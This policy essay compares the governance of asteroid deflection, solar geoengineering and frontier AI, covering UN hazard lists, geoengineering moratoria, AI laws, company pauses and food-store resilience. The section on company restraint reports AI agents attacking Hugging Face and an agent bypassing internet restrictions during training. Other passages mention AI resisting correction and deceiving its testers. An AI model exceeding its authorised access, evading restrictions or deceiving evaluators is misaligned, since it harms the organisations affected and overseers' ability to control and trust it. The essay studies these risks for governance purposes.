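In December 2024, astronomers found 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across. In February, they estimated that it had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations narrowed down its possible paths, and within weeks the chance had fallen almost to zero.

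NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The crash shortened its orbit by about half an hour. To protect the Earth, a tiny push is enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it, over ten years, by

0.01 m/s × 315 million s ≈ 3,150 km.

The push also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the shift to about 9,500 km. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so an asteroid on course for the centre of the planet would miss. The same push a year before impact would move it less than 1,000 km.

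Countries can disagree about who should pay for planetary defence, but none of them wants an asteroid to hit the Earth, and no company would lose business if an impact were prevented. However, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Planetary defence would then need rules governing how people use this ability, as well as telescopes to find asteroids.

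### When people create the hazard

A parliament can ban a geoengineering programme before it starts, or stop a company from training an AI model. Either measure would prevent the hazard itself, whereas evacuation and food stores only limit the damage. Courts can also order the people responsible to stop or to pay damages.

But unlike asteroids, people react to rules. Make Sunsets, a balloon start-up, began in Mexico. After Mexico said it would bar solar geoengineering experiments, the company launched more balloons in California (The Verge, *Go ahead and alter the atmosphere, no one's going to stop you*). An AI company can also respond to rules by moving or threatening to move.

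Some people also oppose rules on these technologies because they would lose the benefits. A government that blocks a geoengineering programme may deny relief to people in dangerous heat, and one that blocks an AI model may delay a new medicine as well as cost investors money. The people affected have a legitimate interest in the decision, so regulators must take their interests into account.

Research on superintelligent AI and solar geoengineering also needs rules, because it can increase the risk being studied. Geoengineering research can produce the equipment for deployment, and AI researchers often have to build a more capable system to study it. Tracking asteroids with a telescope, by contrast, doesn't make an impact more likely. Rules on research have to come early, when evidence of harm is weakest, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

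### AI and the United Nations' list of hazards

Disaster planners have only recently begun to deal with AI. In 2023, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations. For this study, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which of the 302 hazards on the two bodies' list could grow into a global catastrophe.

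Based on 254 survey responses, the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most include deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, infrastructure disruption, and volcanic gases and aerosols. Solar geoengineering, which would imitate volcanic aerosols, is not among the ten. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while 38 said flash floods could and 39 said they could not.

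The ranking measures agreement among respondents rather than how dangerous each hazard is. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, and harmful algal blooms made the top ten. The study is therefore more useful for its account of how disasters spread than as a ranking.

Respondents could not choose AI because it was not on the list of 302 hazards, but they named it and climate change as important omissions. Stauffer and colleagues call both "transformative processes" because they can create or worsen many other hazards. For example, AI could help somebody design a pathogen, or could push a military crisis towards war. Stauffer and colleagues also describe AI as an existential risk in itself.

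This classification fits misuse and gradual harm well, but it fits loss of control less well because an AI system that resisted correction would itself be a hazard, as well as making others worse. The classification also affects who plans for the risk. A health ministry plans for pandemics and a defence ministry for war, but neither may be responsible for a process that worsens both.

Stauffer and colleagues offered their findings for use in an ongoing update of the list. UNDRR and the Council published a revised edition in 2025, so the figure of 302 describes the earlier one. More broadly, Stauffer and colleagues criticize governments for building their disaster systems for events of known frequency and manageable severity. Neither superintelligence nor large-scale geoengineering fits that description.

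### The rules on solar geoengineering

The nearest thing to a worldwide rule on geoengineering is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. In paragraph 8(w), reproduced in *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), the parties asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks. The paragraph exempts "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and assess the environmental effects first.

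This decision has weak legal force, although many people call it a de facto moratorium. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, it "invites" governments to consider the guidance in light of their national circumstances. The United States never joined the convention. A later decision, available on InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental treaties, noted that very few members had reported what they were doing to follow the guidance.

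People also disagree about what the moratorium covers. The campaigner Mary Church argues that it already rules out experiments as well as deployment. The Verge considers the language vague and says it does not apply to small experiments. The text allows some research in a controlled setting, so Church's reading goes too far if she means every experiment. It still partly supports her, because it is hard to call the open sky a controlled setting.

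The convention's members repeated the 2010 wording in 2024, as quoted by the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor. According to ETC Group (2024), which also campaigns against geoengineering, Saudi Arabia alone blocked a further paragraph expressing deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments. The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop the members from strengthening or weakening the text.

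They met again in Yerevan in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they approved all the major negotiating texts, after talks mostly about money for protecting nature. Anyone relying on the 2010 paragraph should check it against the Yerevan decisions. The next meeting is in Quito in 2028.

The UN Environment Assembly has achieved less. Governments proposed resolutions on geoengineering in 2019 and 2024, but withdrew both. The 2024 proposal, from Switzerland, asked only for a panel of experts to study the subject, and the talks still ended in stalemate. Nobody proposed a resolution at the next assembly, in December 2025, but *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes much discussion in corridors and side events.

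The Council of the European Union took a clearer position on 21 April 2026. Church reports that it called for close monitoring, full use of the precautionary principle and a moratorium on deployment to reinforce the one from 2010. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that a lack of proof does not justify ignoring a serious danger. The Council's conclusions guide European diplomacy but do not themselves ban anything.

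Britain opposes deploying solar geoengineering but funds research into it. POST says that the government has no plans to deploy it and that its research agency, ARIA, will support five small outdoor experiments under ARIA's own rules. Britain has no dedicated law on geoengineering, but ordinary pollution permits could apply. Other projects have written their own codes of conduct, and public opposition or conflicts of interest have stopped some of these projects.

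In the United States, federal law requires people to report attempts to modify the weather, but not to get permission. Some states have gone further. Tennessee banned the release of substances to change the temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. A state can stop launches from its own territory, but it can't keep out particles drifting over it at an altitude of 20 kilometres.

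Little prevents a private company from attempting solar geoengineering without permission, and companies have differed in whether they wait for it. Stardust, the best-funded start-up in the field, dropped the outdoor tests it had planned for spring 2026. Its chief executive said it would run such tests only with a government that set the rules. Make Sunsets was still selling "cooling credits" in December 2026, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), and had about $527,000 in cash, enough by its own estimate for 13 months.

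### A ban on use, or research under rules

Some opponents want a non-use agreement, which would be much stricter than a moratorium on deployment. In *Solar geoengineering*, Frank Biermann and colleagues (2022) proposed that governments ban outdoor experiments and refuse to fund the technology's development, grant patents on it, deploy it, or support it in international bodies. Church reports growing support for a non-use agreement among African ministers and small Pacific island states.

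She argues that only large-scale use could reveal the effects, so small trials could not make deployment safe. They could, however, make deployment seem normal and improve the equipment, which is why she calls a moratorium that exempts experiments a Trojan horse. She also argues that no institution could govern the technology for as long as it would have to run.

Supporters of governed research answer that ignorance may not stop a desperate government. If one starts cooling the planet in 2045, everyone will be better off if independent scientists already know which particles destroy ozone and how to trace a release to its source. Research might also find a flaw that ends the debate. If open, public research stops, any research that continues may be private or secret.

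The two sides could agree on more than they sometimes suggest. The non-use proposal would not ban ordinary atmospheric science. Church compares geoengineering to chemical weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries study toxic agents to protect people from them. An agreement on geoengineering could likewise allow modelling and monitoring while banning work on deployment aircraft and nozzles. The remaining dispute would mainly be about outdoor trials, some of which serve both atmospheric science and the development of deployment equipment.

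The scale of the research matters as well. Newsbomb's *Επιστήμονες θέλουν να ψύξουν τον πλανήτη φωτίζοντας τα σύννεφα* (2026), a Greek news report, says that David King, a former British chief scientific adviser, has called for several countries to spend a combined total of about £22.2 billion a year on methods of cooling the climate. That is over 300 times the £67 million the article gives for Britain's research, and more than the earlier estimate for cooling the whole planet by one degree. King's figure also covers other methods, such as refreezing the Arctic. Still, a budget of that size would create companies and jobs that depend on the work continuing, which is what Church fears. Modelling and monitoring cost far less, so the case for them doesn't depend on King's case for the larger budget.

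A non-use agreement would be most effective at restraining governments that already care about their reputation, and less effective against a free driver. To deal with a free driver, it is worth being able to detect a programme and assess its effects, whether or not there is a ban.

### The rules on frontier AI

More binding law applies to AI than to geoengineering, though little of it can stop a company from building a dangerous system. The law with the widest reach, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Developers who don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

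The EU has postponed other parts. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), rules for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, address serious harms but not loss of control.

California and New York have acted on AI risk before Congress has. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, so AI is already part of ordinary disaster management there. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

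The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

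Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The most direct restraint in 2026 came from the companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training, and the company then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had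 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

These decisions show that companies can stop work worth a great deal of money to them. But the delays were short. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, losing two weeks of progress shortens it by only about 8%. The companies also chose when to stop and when to resume. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. This makes its commitment weakest in a close race, when people would need it most.

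### Halting AI development or pacing it

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

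Others want development to stop, including the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. If Aaron Scher, quoted earlier, is right that current methods would lead to catastrophe, slowing down only postpones it unless somebody finds better methods in the time gained.

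A halt is also easier to verify than an agreed speed of development. Inspectors could check a ban on training runs above a certain size by counting chips and watching data centres, whereas a company's speed also depends on improvements to its methods, which inspectors may never see.

People who prefer pacing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that a long halt would withhold benefits. They also worry that when a halt ends, capability could jump instead of rising in steps, rather like the warming in a termination shock. If better methods make the same chips three times as effective each year, the first large training run after a two-year ban could use the equivalent of nine times as much computing power as before, even without new chips. Ending the ban gradually would reduce this danger.

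Some reject both courses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. Their position would be reasonable if serious failures always appeared early and companies always fixed them in time. The incidents of 2026 appeared early, but some reached other organisations' computers before anyone stopped them.

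A country cannot keep up either pacing or halting for long if its rivals carry on. The two approaches differ most on whether people will recognise when they have to stop. Anyone who doubts that they will should prefer a limit set in advance to a judgement made while countries are competing, even if that means stopping too soon.

### Where the rules apply

In solar geoengineering, the earliest and smallest activities receive the strictest scrutiny. An outdoor trial that releases a few kilograms may face public hearings, environmental assessment and protests. For AI, many rules have little effect until a company sells its product. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, or the September incident, which happened during training.

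| Instrument | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The 2010 biodiversity decision, with weak legal force, and bans in a few American states | No general legal ban, only temporary pauses by companies |
| Licence | Ordinary pollution permits in some countries | None for training in the EU or the United States; China requires a security review of many public chatbots |
| Audit | Environmental assessment of some outdoor trials | Risk assessments under EU law, and voluntary promises of outside auditors |
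| Liability | General law on harm, but causes are hard to prove | General law on harm, with new EU product rules from December 2026 |
| Monitoring | Satellites and aircraft, but no worldwide system built for this purpose | Incident reports and company tests, much of it confidential |

Under the new European rules, software counts as a product, so somebody injured by a defective AI system can seek compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Liability works best for harms of ordinary size. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the fear of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

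A farmer seeking compensation for a drought would first have to show that a geoengineering programme caused it, rather than natural variation in the weather. Governments could avoid years of argument by creating a fund that pays whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, whatever the cause. The fund would help the farmer, but it would not penalise the operator for causing harm.

### What the two fields could borrow

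AI companies could treat risky internal tests more like outdoor solar geoengineering experiments. Before 1,200 AI agents practise breaking into computers, an outside reviewer could check which systems the agents can reach and who would be harmed if they escaped the test environment. Evaluators embedded in the company might do this, if they can delay a test and don't depend on the company for future work.

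Geoengineering researchers could borrow incident reports and emergency channels from AI governance. In the London exercise described earlier, a direct line between the American and Chinese governments and a public register of flights might have cleared up the unfounded suspicions within hours. A register would also help Europe monitor the geopolitics of geoengineering, as Lazard urges it to do.

People in both fields also have reason to distrust codes that researchers or companies write for themselves. Such a code can be useful while lawmakers prepare a law, but whoever wrote it can change it when following it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

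Geoengineering would be easier to verify from outside than AI. Instruments on the ground and in space can detect a large layer of aerosols, so inspectors could verify a good deal without entering the country concerned. Inspecting AI requires access to the company, because a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show what a model has learned or whether it is deceiving its testers.

AI is also far more embedded in the economy than solar geoengineering. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Tom's Hardware. All known funding for solar geoengineering research from 2007 to 2025 is less than 0.05% of that amount. A worldwide halt to AI development would affect pension funds, chip factories and users who want better models, whereas a worldwide ban on geoengineering would close a few start-ups. Arguments that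 sustain a ban on geoengineering may therefore not be enough to sustain one on AI development.

### Protection that helps whatever the cause

Some measures help whatever the cause of the disaster. Stauffer and colleagues suggest looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that stop one failure from causing the next. Food stores can do this after an eruption, a nuclear war or a termination shock, because lost harvests would cause many of the deaths in all three.

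Suppose that the world keeps enough grain for four months. If harvests fall by 10%, the store can fill the gap for

4 months ÷ 0.1 = 40 months.

If harvests fall by half, stored food lasts only eight months. People could stretch it by eating the grain that would otherwise feed animals, about a third of the world's cereals. They would still have to move the food to where it was needed. A country that banned exports to protect its own citizens could leave people elsewhere to starve, even if the world as a whole had enough.

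Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 (one step below a supereruption) or more at one in six per century. They cite an estimate that such an eruption could cut the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people, but found no global fund devoted to preparing for one. Grain stores kept for an eruption would also give the operators of a geoengineering programme time to restart it after a breakdown, though the stores would not stop the planet from warming.

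Robust infrastructure helps in a similar way. Spare transformers could restore electricity after a solar storm or a cyberattack. Paper records and manual controls would let a hospital keep running without its software, which would make it easier to switch off a misbehaving AI system.

A hostile AI would be harder to prepare for than a natural disaster because it could study the preparations. A storm that destroys one of ten grain stores at random leaves the other nine, but an intelligent attacker might cut off all ten by disabling the software that runs the ports. Grain stores and manual controls could still help a great deal if the AI were clumsy, or if people needed a few months to shut it down. They would probably only delay extinction if a superintelligence were determined to kill everyone and able to hunt for survivors.
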